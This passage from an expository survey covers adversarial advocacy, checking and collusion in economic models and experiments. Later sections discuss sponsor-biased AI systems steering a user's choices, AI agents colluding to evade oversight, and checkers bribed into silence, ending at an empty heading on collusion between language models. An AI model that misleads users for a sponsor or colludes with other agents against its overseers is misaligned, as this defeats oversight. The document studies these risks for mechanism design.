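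So far the investigator has had to report everything he finds. If he can hide evidence, a neutral investigator who finds both kinds will report only one, so that the budget changes and he gets paid. This makes him cheaper to motivate, because finding both kinds no longer loses him his pay. His expected pay falls to 2.43, provided the prime minister still acts on what he reports. That is still more than the advocates cost, and in 9% of cases she changes a budget she would have left alone if she had seen all the evidence.

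Beniers and colleagues point out that agents who must work to get information look only for what they want to supply, so advocates in their model have nothing to hide. An advocate who found evidence for the other side by accident would still have reason to hide it, and the principal would then depend on the opponent's search.

### Searching in turn

Searches take time, and one side may find something while the other is still looking. Beniers and colleagues show that this can make advocates much more expensive. Suppose that evidence for each side exists with probability 0.5 and that one period of searching finds it, if it exists, with probability 0.6. The first period's search succeeds with probability 0.3, as before. If it fails, the evidence is less likely to exist, so a second period's search succeeds with probability of only about 0.17.

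If the advocate for a rise finds evidence in the first period and everyone learns of it, the best the advocate for a cut can do is keep the budget unchanged. She will stop searching unless she is also paid for that outcome. The prime minister must therefore pay *K*/*y* for an unchanged budget, where *y* is the probability of success in the second period. Here that is 5.83. An idle advocate now has a good chance of being paid, so the reward for winning has to rise to 2*K*/*y*, or 11.67. Each advocate expects to earn 5.83 for effort that costs her 1.7 on average.

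The prime minister can avoid most of this by keeping finds secret until both advocates have finished, or by having them search one after the other:

| Arrangement | Periods needed | Chance of finding evidence that exists | Expected pay per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search together, finds announced at once | 2 | 84% | 5.83 |
| Search together, finds announced at the end | 2 | 84% | 2.45 |
| One period each, in turn | 2 | 60% | 1.00 |
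| Two periods each, in turn | 4 | 84% | 2.45 |

Taking turns saves money because the prime minister can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found. If the first has found evidence for a rise, the second earns her reward by keeping the budget unchanged. Otherwise she earns it by winning a cut. Either way, she gets paid only if she finds something. Beniers and colleagues compare this with the budget process in most European countries, where spending ministries first make the case for more money and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut their proposals. Taking turns either slows the decision or makes the search less thorough.

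In the model, if both advocates start together and the one who is behind gets a new contract after the first find, both would put off searching in the hope of getting the better terms. Giving the new contract to a third person would solve this.

Taking turns can also save effort when the only choice is whether to approve a project. A principal who would reject the project without further evidence can first pay for a search for its benefits, and look for drawbacks only if that search succeeds. With *a* = 0.3 and *K* = 1, the expected cost of searching falls from 2 to 1.3.

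In other jobs, the order of the tasks can make it better to hire one agent for both. *Job Design with Conflicting Tasks Reconsidered* (Schmitz, 2012) models two tasks done in sequence, where success in the first makes effort on the second less effective. After a success, the principal must therefore offer a larger reward for the second task, and the prospect of earning it gives a single agent an extra reason to succeed at the first. Unlike the prime minister, Schmitz's principal can pay for success at each task separately.

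### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

Legal systems face a similar choice between adversarial procedures, in which the parties present their cases to an impartial arbitrator, and inquisitorial procedures, in which the arbitrator investigates. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. This is because the arbitrator can choose which party bears the burden of proof, and that party loses if neither side proves its case.

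To see how the burden of proof helps, suppose a buyer claims that a machine arrived broken, and the arbitrator initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. The supplier has a 90% chance of holding proof of the machine's condition and the buyer has a 30% chance. Each shows proof only if it helps their own case. If neither shows any, the arbitrator should rule for the buyer, because a supplier who had sent a working machine would probably have been able to prove it. She is then wrong only when the machine worked and the supplier had no proof, which happens in 5% of cases.

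An arbitrator who investigated alone and had a 60% chance of finding proof, the average of the two parties' chances, would have to guess in the other 40% of cases. She would be wrong in half of those, or 20% of all cases. In this example, the rivals do better only because one is better informed and the arbitrator knows which. Two equally informed rivals would again do no better than one neutral investigator.

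*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) is less favourable to the adversarial approach, concluding that neither procedure is always better. In its model, the parties have better information than an inquisitor, but each produces the evidence that most favours its own side, and the court bases its estimate on the difference between these extremes. An idealised inquisitor averages all the evidence gathered. A principal choosing between the two procedures therefore has to weigh the parties' better information against the information lost when she sees only the evidence that most favours each side.

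### Wasted effort

The economist Gordon Tullock objected that adversarial procedure is wasteful because much of the money goes to efforts to mislead the court and to the other side's efforts to counter them. In the standard model of such a contest, which is named after him, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If two equally matched sides are fighting over $100, each spends $25 in equilibrium, although their chances would also be even if each spent $1.

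This objection is strongest when advocates spend only on persuasion. In Dewatripont and Tirole's setting, they spend on evidence that can change the decision, and the principal controls how much each advocate has at stake. An advocate who can win at most 4.76 has no reason to spend 25. But the principal doesn't set the stakes for litigants and lobbyists, and those stakes may be far larger than the value of a better decision.

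The two advocates duplicate little of each other's searching, because they look for different things. The budget example involves two searches whether one investigator or two advocates do them. Hiring a second person does add the cost of teaching them the background. If the prime minister has to spend *F* on briefing each person she hires, advocates cost her 2 + 2*F* and a neutral investigator costs 3.5 + *F*, so the advocates are cheaper as long as *F* is below 1.5.

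Tullock's objection is about resources used up, however, and the extra 1.5 paid to the neutral investigator is a transfer from the prime minister. Anyone who counts only the effort and the briefings will prefer the neutral investigator whenever pay can induce him to search on both sides. The case for advocates is then that they save the principal money, or that she cannot get a full search any other way.

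### Unequal resources

A principal who hires both advocates can pay them equally, but rivals who pay for their own searches may have very different amounts to gain. Kusterer studies this problem in a chapter written with Florian Gössl and Achim Wambach. Two firms want to merge, and a judge will decide whether to let them. The merger raises three issues, and on each there may be evidence in favour, evidence against, both or neither. The firms search for favourable evidence on every issue because the merger would be very profitable. A regulator can search for evidence against the merger, but its officials gain much less from winning.

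If the difference in stakes is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which the regulator does not search at all. Searching takes effort, and the firms' evidence will often outweigh whatever the regulator finds. The judge knows she is hearing only one side and allows for the evidence against the merger that probably exists. But she can only allow for the average amount, so she sometimes approves a harmful merger or blocks a good one.

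One remedy is for the judge to consider only two of the three issues. Each search then raises the regulator's chance of winning by more, so the regulator may find it worthwhile to match the firms' efforts, in which case the judge hears both sides of those two issues. Suppose that each kind of evidence exists on each issue with probability 0.3. If dropping an issue leads a regulator that would not have searched to search fully, the expected loss from wrong decisions falls by about a fifth. If the probability is below about 0.27 or above about 0.73, the remedy increases the expected loss, because the judge loses more by ignoring one issue than she gains from hearing both sides of the other two.

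## What the judge must be able to do

In theory, even a naive judge can learn the truth from rivals with opposed interests, as long as she recognises a proof when she sees one. Many judges can't do this. A patient who hears two specialists disagree about a scan may be unable to tell which of them has refuted the other. She might still learn something if she knows what each specialist stands to gain, or if she can check some of what they tell her. But she may just trust whoever sounds more certain. Researchers have studied how people cope in this position, mostly by having students solve puzzles or volunteers play jurors.

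### A contest over mathematics problems

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, recruited 324 students from undergraduate classes to answer mathematics problems from the SAT, the American college admission test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Subjects gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. A control group worked alone.

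In the other groups, the experimenter picked two subjects at random before each problem, showed them the correct answer and let each tell the rest either "a" or "b". One expert gained 50 cents for every subject who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were the reverse. Subjects knew that the experts were adversaries, but not which one was on their side. Everyone sat behind partitions, and the experimenter drew the experts again for each problem, so nobody could build a reputation.

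In theory, subjects should ignore both experts. If they hear "a" and "b", they can't tell which expert is friendly, and if they hear "a" twice, both experts could be lying. If everyone ignores the experts, they gain nothing by lying or being honest, so the theory does not predict how often they will tell the truth.

Subjects who heard the experts were about 14 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 28 points. The gain came from problems on which both experts told the truth, where the chance of a correct answer rose by 37 points. Subjects seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were right, and both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

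This rule of thumb worked because some hostile experts told the truth against their own interests. A hostile expert who understood the rule would always contradict the friendly one, so subjects would always hear two different answers.

Boudreau and McCubbins also tried adding other rules. In some conditions, experts paid a penalty of $15, $5 or $1 for each lie. In others, the experimenter checked the statements, either always or half the time, and replaced any lie with the correct answer before the subjects heard it. Some of these checks also cost a liar $1 or $2. In a final set of conditions, the experts exchanged reasons over up to three rounds, either for free or at $1 a time, and subjects read the transcript. The paper gives the results as changes in probability, here in percentage points:

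| Rule added to competition | Truthful statements, compared with competition alone | Correct answers, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +14* |
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 | +56 |
| $5 penalty | +45 | +50 |
| $1 penalty | +41 | +51 |
| Always checked, no penalty | +22* | +54 |
| Always checked, $1 penalty | +46 | +58 |
| Always checked, $2 penalty | all truthful | +60 |
| Checked half the time, no penalty | +5* | +23 |
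| Checked half the time, $1 penalty | +41 | +46 |
| Checked half the time, $2 penalty | +35 | +40 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11* | +44 |
| Exchange of reasons at $1 each | −5* | +43 |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

A $15 penalty makes honesty more profitable than lying for both experts. With 11 subjects, the usual number, a lie can improve the hostile expert's earnings by at most $11, from a loss of $5.50 to a gain of $5.50. With a $1 penalty, a lie is profitable if it turns just two right answers into wrong ones. Yet experts were about as honest with the small penalty as with the large one, possibly because a lie about an easy problem would have fooled hardly anyone.

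Checks without penalties did not make experts significantly more honest, since experts lost nothing when caught. These checks did not always help the subjects either. Checking half the time without a penalty did not leave subjects significantly better off than competition alone.

The exchange of reasons helped subjects without making the experts more honest. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so subjects always saw two conflicting answers. They still did much better than subjects who heard the experts' answers without reasons, presumably because a reason gave them something they could check.

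### Weaker judges and harder problems

*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) used the same experimental design to compare subjects with different levels of mathematical skill. The stronger half had SAT mathematics scores of 680 or more, roughly the top tenth nationally. The weaker half ranged from the 27th to the 87th percentile, so many of them were still above average. A problem counted as hard if fewer than half of the control group got it right. The table gives estimated earnings per problem in cents. Subjects could earn at most 50 cents per problem, but some of the statistical model's estimates are slightly higher.

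| | Weaker subjects | Stronger subjects | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competition alone | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Free exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Always checked, no penalty | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

Competing testimony by itself did not help the weaker subjects, who earned 7 cents per problem when they heard the experts and 9 cents when they worked alone. Stronger subjects earned 19 cents, perhaps because they could more often work out the answer and see which expert was lying. On hard problems, subjects who heard the experts earned 13 cents instead of 2, but that was only half what they earned on easy problems.

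The two papers describe the same weak average effect, although the first concludes that competition by itself improves decisions and the second that it tends not to. In the 2008 data, competition alone did not significantly raise earnings, and the clear improvement came only when both experts happened to tell the truth. Competition therefore gives a judge little help when the experts contradict each other, which is when she most needs it.

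It is safer to conclude from Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment that exchanging reasons helped both weaker and stronger subjects a great deal than that it closed the gap between them. They conclude that it closed the gap because the remaining difference was not statistically significant, but with free reasons that difference was 7 cents, the same as in the control group. The $15 penalty came much closer to closing the gap, leaving a difference of 1 cent.

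Reasons also helped much more on easy problems than on hard ones. Compared with competition alone, they raised earnings on easy problems from 25 to 45 cents, but earnings on hard problems stayed at about 12 cents. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments about hard problems were too difficult for most subjects or turned into accusations of lying. Penalties worked better on hard problems. Someone who knows that a lie would cost an expert $15 can accept an answer without understanding it. But she has to know about the penalty, and the experimenters quizzed subjects to make sure they understood the rules.

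The estimates for individual rules are rough. When the experimenter checked half the time, subjects earned 43 cents on hard problems if the penalty for a detected lie was $1, but only 14 cents if it was $2. There is no obvious reason for the larger penalty to do worse.

Mathematics problems are useful for this research because the experimenter knows the right answers and can tell whether a rule improved decisions. They are less useful for estimating how large the improvement would be elsewhere. The hostile experts were students with a few dollars at stake, who picked their reasons from a short menu or wrote their own. A professional advocate whose career was at risk would probably mislead people more skilfully. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) note in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* that subjects also began with different, unmeasured beliefs about the answers. This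 makes it hard to say how much a rational subject should have learned from the experts.

### Scepticism and sensitivity to quality

The correct verdict in a real trial is rarely known, so researchers who study jurors vary the quality of the evidence and test whether verdicts change with it. An opposing expert is meant to make jurors more sensitive to quality, so that they rely on sound studies and dismiss flawed ones. But the expert may just make them more sceptical, so that they rely less on every study.

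Suppose a juror relies on 70% of the studies she hears about, whether they are sound or flawed. If she becomes more sceptical, she relies on 40% of both kinds. If she becomes more sensitive, she relies on 80% of sound studies and 20% of flawed ones. The table shows how often she makes a mistake, by relying on a flawed study or dismissing a sound one.

| Share of studies that are sound | Mistakes at first | Mistakes if more sceptical | Mistakes if more sensitive |
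|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 56% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 62% | 44% | 20% |

Scepticism reduces her mistakes only if most of the studies are flawed, whereas sensitivity helps in all three cases.

American courts rely on judges, lawyers and jurors to tell sound science from flawed science. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. It argued that cross-examination and contrary evidence would limit the damage from any that got in. The psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews tests of these assumptions in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one test, judges were as likely to admit a flawed study as a sound one. Attorneys who read the same materials did no better. About 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, whatever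 the quality of the research, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones.

Kovera and Lora Levett tested whether an opposing expert would help jurors. In one experiment, jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some read no opposing testimony, some read standard testimony from a prosecution expert, and some read a prosecution expert's criticism of the research methods. Jurors who read opposing testimony convicted more often, and neither the soundness of the defence expert's research nor the opponent's discussion of its methods made a difference. Opposing testimony would therefore hurt an innocent defendant with good scientific evidence as much as a guilty one with bad evidence.

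*Expert Evidence*, Margaret Kovera's summary of her laboratory's research, reports that opposing experts do identify the flaws when asked to testify against flawed research, but that jurors take the disagreement as a sign that experts are "hired guns" and that scientists have not reached a consensus. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, also found general scepticism in three studies, whose materials included a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial.

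Something similar can happen when a single expert warns jurors about a type of evidence. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors’ Perceptions* describes a study in which jurors who heard an expert on false confessions were less likely to convict, whether or not the interrogators had used false evidence to get the confession.

Better explanations can sometimes make jurors more sensitive to flaws in research. Kovera reports one experiment in which an opposing expert succeeded by using a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a study and why they undermined its conclusions. Cross-examination by a well-informed lawyer helped jurors notice a missing control group, but not that a test gave unreliable results or failed to measure what it was supposed to measure.

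Written transcripts let researchers change one detail of a case and keep everything else the same, which makes them a good way to test whether jurors notice a particular flaw. But people who read a transcript by themselves don't watch the witnesses or argue with other jurors, and their verdict has no real consequences. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, came closer to a real trial by having 192 students listen to recorded testimony and deliberate in 32 juries of six. A worker claimed that chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer, and each side called an expert who had studied the effects of PCBs on rats. One expert's study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other's had none of these.

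All the juries heard lawyers attack both experts' credentials, pay and record of testifying for one side. Half also heard a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weaker study. Before deliberating, these jurors rated both experts about 4.5 on a six-point credibility scale. Afterwards, they rated the expert with the sound study 5.1 and the other 3.5. Jurors who heard only the personal attacks rated them 4.8 and 4.4 after deliberating. Exposing the flaws therefore made jurors more sensitive, because they came to trust the better expert more and the other less.

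Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the better study supported. The others either chose the opposite verdict or failed to agree within half an hour.

### Substance and manner

Ideally, a judge would give more weight to claims she can check and ignore how confident or pleasant the speaker is. In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, jurors found an expert less persuasive when he was arrogant and disagreeable, even though they had detailed information about the quality of his evidence. Jurors treated a dislikeable expert with high-quality evidence much like a likeable expert with low-quality evidence. In *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009), experts who showed moderate confidence got the highest credibility ratings.

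People may recognise the better evidence but fail to use it when they decide. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, participants rated testimony based on research as stronger and more credible than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect these ratings.

Attention to credentials can also help a judge reach the right answer. Salerno and colleagues found that juries were more likely to reach the verdict supported by the sound study when the jurors who already favoured that verdict spent more of their time on matters such as the experts' credentials rather than their research. These arguments may have persuaded jurors who could not follow the science, but jurors on the wrong side could use them just as easily.

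### Knowing what each side wants

Albertazzi and colleagues ran an experiment in which the judge knew what each party wanted, unlike the subjects who answered mathematics problems, who did not know which expert was friendly. Two senders saw a number between −100 and 100, and the judge had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender always wanted her to guess positive, and the other always wanted negative. Each sent her a private report of the number and could lie, but bigger lies cost more. In another version, only one sender could report.

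Knowing the senders' interests should help the decision-maker interpret their reports. Suppose one sender reports 30 and the other −10. The first has no reason to understate the number and the second has no reason to overstate it, so the number probably lies between −10 and 30. If both have exaggerated by the same amount, which she can't be sure of, the number is 10 and she should guess positive.

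In the experiment, decision-makers who heard both senders were on average no better informed than those who heard only one. They sometimes trusted a report too much and sometimes doubted one they should have believed. Total spending on misreporting roughly doubled, which is broadly consistent with Tullock's criticism of adversarial procedure.

Judges may not need to know what each side wants. Albertazzi and colleagues describe two experiments from 2019 in which consulting a second expert did not improve decisions, and one from 2016 in which two experts revealed nearly everything even though their preferences were private. All three experiments used cheap talk, but they differed in other ways, such as whether the experts spoke at the same time or in turn.

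Competition may do more good when parties can withhold evidence but not lie about it. Albertazzi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Sheth in which competition of this kind led senders to disclose more and left the people receiving the information better off. *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) also found that competing sellers disclosed more, but buyers became less sceptical about what the sellers had left out, which cancelled the benefit. Describing the market as competitive was enough to make buyers less careful, so a seller might be able to exploit them by appearing to have rivals.

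## Shared interests, collusion and common blind spots

A rival is useful only if he speaks up when the agent's work is bad. In the worked example comparing monitoring with its substitutes, a rival who costs 1 per report flags 90% of the defective ones. Relying on him is worth 6.4 per report to the principal, and inspecting everything herself is worth 4. Now suppose that he stays silent with probability *q*, whatever he has found, and that the principal takes his silence to mean that the report is sound. When he stays silent she accepts everything and has wasted his fee, which leaves her with a value of 1. On average she gets

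6.4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 6.4 − 5.4*q*.

Inspecting everything is better once *q* exceeds about 0.44. Above about 0.81, she would do better to accept every report unread and save the fee.

A rival may stay silent about an agent's faults because the two share an interest, as when both sell the same kind of product and want buyers to think well of it. He may also collude with the agent, either for money or through an unspoken understanding. Or he may be honest and diligent but overlook the same faults as the agent, so that their errors are correlated. A principal can deal with a shared interest by finding a checker who wants something different, and with collusion by paying more for an exposed fault than the agent would pay to hide it. Rewards don't solve the problem of correlated errors, because a checker can't report a fault he is unable to see.

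### Advisers who lean the same way

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) study a principal who consults two biased advisers. Both advisers know the truth, but their advice is cheap talk. Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each party's loss is the squared difference between the chosen budget and the one it wants. The principal wants the right budget, and the first adviser wants 2.5 more.

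If she consults only this adviser, he can't credibly name an exact figure, because she would expect him to have added a little. At best, he can tell her which of four ranges contains the right figure: 0–10, 10–30, 30–60 or 60–100. She then chooses the midpoint of that range. If the right figure is exactly 30, he wants 32.5, halfway between 20 and 45, the midpoints of the ranges on either side. If it is below 30, he prefers 20 over 45, and if it is above 30, he prefers 45, so he has no reason to lie about which side of 30 it is on. The ranges get wider towards the top because high figures are harder to believe from someone who wants a high budget.

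Adding a second adviser who wants 11.1 more than the right figure can leave the principal worse informed. Krishna and Morgan describe an equilibrium for these biases in which the ranges become 0–0.6, 0.6–12.2, 12.2–33.9 and 33.9–100, and the principal's typical error (root mean square) rises from about 9 to about 16. She could get back to 9 by ignoring the second adviser, but she could do no better, because Krishna and Morgan prove that when both advisers lean the same way, also consulting the less loyal one never helps. The more loyal adviser might want to correct the other's larger exaggerations, but neither wants to correct smaller ones.

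If the advisers have opposite biases, consulting both is better than consulting one, unless both are extremists. In the budget example, an adviser who wanted at least 25 more than the right figure would reveal nothing if consulted alone. Two opposed advisers who would each reveal nothing alone can sometimes reveal the exact figure over part of the range, but never over the whole range if each speaks only once. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that they may reveal everything if the principal lets them rebut each other in an extended debate.

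These results depend on how the principal uses the advice. Krishna and Morgan note that a second adviser would help, even with a similar bias, if neither adviser knew about the other. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a second expert can help even if he is at least as biased as the first, and that the principal prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. In that model, she can benefit from committing to an "element of surprise".

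A principal can also learn more from biased advisers when a decision has several parts. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that two well-informed advisers can then reveal everything they know, even if their biases are large, provided the biases point along different lines. Suppose one adviser wants to spend too much but has no preference about where, while the other wants too much of the money to go to the north but agrees with the principal about the total. She can ask the first where to spend the money and the second how much to spend, because neither has a reason to lie about the part he is asked about.

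### When several biases cancel out

A principal with more than two advisers may not need any pair of them to be opposed, as long as their biases cancel out overall. Natalie Collina and colleagues make this idea precise in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from taking action *a* when the truth is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be the payoff to the *i*-th AI system, or to the company behind it. The condition is that there are weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

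|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε for every *a* and *y*.

The user's preferences must lie within ε of some weighted average of the systems' preferences (a point in their "convex hull"), but the user does not have to know the weights.

The main example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's payoff depends on the patient's welfare, but is also higher if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two companies, and each sale adds 3 points to the payoff of the seller's system. If every patient needs one drug or the other, the average of the two systems' payoffs includes 1.5 points from the sale whichever drug is prescribed. Those points don't affect which drug scores higher, so the biases cancel exactly and ε is zero.

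The biases no longer cancel exactly if the doctor can also prescribe nothing. The table shows the payoffs for a patient who would do best without a drug, first when each company gains only from its own sales, and then when each also gains 5 points from any prescription. Companies might share this interest if they all want doctors to treat milder cases.

| | Drug A | Drug B | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|
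| Benefit to the patient | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| System A, own sales only | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| System B, own sales only | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Average | 7.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| System A, with the shared interest | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| System B, with the shared interest | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| Average | 12.5 | 10.5 | 8 |

When the companies gain only from their own sales, system B has a reason to tell the doctor that this patient needs no drug. The average still favours prescribing by 1.5 points, which could mislead her in closer cases, but more competitors would reduce this bias, to 0.3 points with ten companies. If the companies share an interest in prescribing, both systems prefer either drug to none, and neither will correct the other. The average then favours prescribing by at least 5 points, however many companies join the market.

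Collina and colleagues prove three main results about what the user gets in equilibrium. In their model, each company first commits to a rule for how its system will converse, much as a developer releases a model with fixed weights. The user then decides how to use the systems.

The first theorem applies if a single perfectly aligned system could lead the user to the best action given everything she and the systems know. In every equilibrium, she then does at least as well as she would with that system, minus 2ε. This holds because the user would learn the best action and take it if any one company switched to the rule an aligned system would use. No company gains by switching in equilibrium, so the weighted average of the companies' payoffs is no higher when she takes the best action than it is in equilibrium. That average is within ε of the user's own payoff, apart from a constant, so the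 best action can improve her payoff by at most 2ε. In the drug example with equal weights, 2ε is 1.5 points without the shared interest and 6.5 with it.

The second theorem assumes only that an aligned system could teach the user roughly how good each action is, but it requires her to report her honest estimates throughout the conversation and choose her action partly at random, with better actions more likely. If her estimate for action *a* is μₐ, she chooses it with probability proportional to exp(λμₐ), where λ sets how strongly she favours the better actions. Because of this randomness, a small change in what she learns only slightly changes her probability of choosing each action.

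This guarantee is weak for conversations of realistic length. With two actions, λ = 10 and payoffs between 0 and 1, the formula guarantees that she loses no more than about 0.26 on top of the 2ε only after about 10²⁴ rounds of conversation. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem does not show this.

In the third theorem, the user tries all the systems and then uses only the one that serves her best. She again gets at least what an aligned system would give her, minus 2ε. This holds without any assumption about what an aligned system could teach her. If she were getting less, any company could win her over by adopting the aligned rule, and at least one would gain from doing so. The result makes an evaluation period followed by an exclusive contract look attractive, provided the user can tell which system serves her best.

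Collina and colleagues tested whether the main condition is realistic. They had GPT-4.1 mini play an everyday person with common sense and score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. These scores stood in for the user's preferences. The same model then scored the scenarios under 100 reworded versions of the prompt. The best weighted average of these versions had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single version. For film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with average human ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71%. Weighting every version equally worked much less well, and for films it was worse than the best single version.

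The ETHICS test was an easy one, because the model that played the user also played the systems. Opinion polls were a harder test. Collina and colleagues compared the answers of individual Americans to Pew Research Center surveys with those of nine language models. A weighted combination of models again matched people better than any single model did, and adding models generally helped. (The weights in this comparison did not have to add up to 1.)

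The experiments measured average error, but the theorems depend on the largest error over the outcomes that matter. A combination that fits well on average may still be far off on the one question where all the systems are biased in the same direction, as the drug companies are on whether to prescribe at all.

Developers might also satisfy the condition by accident, if each tried to match the user's preferences and erred in a random direction. Collina and colleagues calculate how many systems this would take, assuming the errors are independent. With 10 actions, 100 possible states of the world and a tolerance of 0.1, it takes 530 systems to be 95% sure that their simple average is close enough to the user's preferences. In simulated markets with at most six systems, though, the user usually did better than the guarantee, and adding a second system often brought a large improvement.

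All three theorems assume that each company acts alone. They show only that no company could gain by changing its own rule, so they do not cover companies that make deals with each other.

### Supervisors who take bribes

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes how a supervisor and the person supervised can make a private deal. In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the factory owner sees only that they have arrived. An engineer checks a sample and reports how many are faulty. If her salary does not depend on her report, she has no reason to lie, and the owner can cut the worker's pay for each fault she finds.

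But the worker will then share some of that pay with an engineer who keeps quiet. If they can hide the payment, the owner learns nothing, however much he spends, and might as well not hire the engineer. This result depends on the owner seeing only whether the goods are delivered. If he can also observe something related to quality, such as how many customers return the goods, he can tie the engineer's pay to it and get some benefit from hiring her.

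Tirole expected most hidden transfers to take forms other than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French organisations, one of them the state tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their workers and the owners struggled to get information from the foremen. Long relationships make such tacit agreements easier to keep, which Tirole suggests helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. The same worry applies to auditors, because the firms they audit usually pay them.

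To prevent a deal, the principal has to make reporting at least as profitable as silence. If a proven fault would cost the agent *L*, he will pay up to *L* to suppress it. Let *k* be the fraction of a bribe's value that is left after the trouble of hiding it. A reward *r* for each proven fault is then collusion-proof if

*r* ≥ *kL*.

Suppose the agent in the worked example loses 10 when the principal rejects a report, and can pass money to the rival without waste. The rival's reward for reporting a defect must then be 10, to match the largest bribe the agent would pay. The rival finds a defect in 18% of reports, so the reward costs 1.8 per report on average and can replace his fee of 1. The principal's value falls from 6.4 to 5.6, which is still better than inspecting everything. If half of any bribe were wasted, a reward of 5 would be enough, at an average cost of 0.9 per report. A flat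 fee of 0.1 would cover the rest of the rival's costs, and the value would return to 6.4. Making side payments harder can therefore lower the cost of preventing collusion.

The required reward also rises with the agent's stake. If he had more than about 19 to lose, the principal would do better to inspect everything herself. Harsh penalties for bad work therefore increase the required reward, because the agent will pay more to avoid them. Tirole concludes that the threat of collusion can severely limit the incentives an organisation can use.

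An agent can also pay a supervisor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from a deal to misreport what the supervisor has already found. Paying for a check to be skipped can be harder to prevent, because the rival who skips it also saves himself the work. In the example, checking a report costs him 1, and the agent would pay up to 1.8 to avoid the check before anyone knows whether the report is defective. The expected reward therefore has to be at least 2.8 per report, which means paying about 15.6 for each proven fault. The principal's value drops to 4.6, only slightly more than she would get by inspecting everything.

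All these rewards require proof of the fault, since a rival paid for unproven accusations could also threaten honest agents with them.

### Making deals harder to strike

One remedy is to hire a second checker. If both checkers find the same fault, the agent has to bribe each of them with at least as much as the principal would pay for reporting it, so each reward can be half what a single checker would need. In an unpublished term paper, Xiong concludes that a second checker is always worth the cost in a model with collusion-proof pay. But the saving from smaller rewards disappears if only one checker finds the fault, or if the two can bargain with the agent as a group.

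Competition authorities use a related idea to break up cartels. They offer leniency to the first member that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a European truck cartel whose members the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, the firm that revealed the cartel, avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion.

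Idowu and colleagues propose similar rules for AI agents, with the largest benefit for the first agent to report a collusive arrangement. They point out that it may be hard to identify the agent responsible for an arrangement that nobody planned. A developer can also slightly change a penalised model and release it under a new name, which makes lasting punishment difficult to enforce.

A principal can also exploit the fact that bribes must be negotiated, and negotiations often fail when one side does not know what the other would accept. Suppose the agent would lose either 4 or 10 from exposure, with equal probability, and only he knows which. A rival who can make a single demand would always get 4 if he asked for it. If he asks for 10, he gets it half the time, for an average of 5. He therefore asks for 10, and an agent who would lose only 4 refuses. Even a token reward then gives the rival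 a reason to report that agent, so half of the faults are exposed. If the rival had known that the agent would lose only 4, the principal would have needed a reward of 4 to expose these faults.

Cooperation between informed parties can also help the principal. Martimort and Semenov (2008), in *The Informational Effects of Competition and Collusion in Legislative Politics*, model a legislature that sets a policy after hearing from two interest groups, each of which knows only its own preferences. When the groups' aims are close to the legislature's, it does better if they form a coalition, share what they know and report their joint interest, but when their aims are further away, it does better if they compete. A coalition whose members cannot credibly share information with each other is never the best arrangement for the legislature.

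### Collusion between language models

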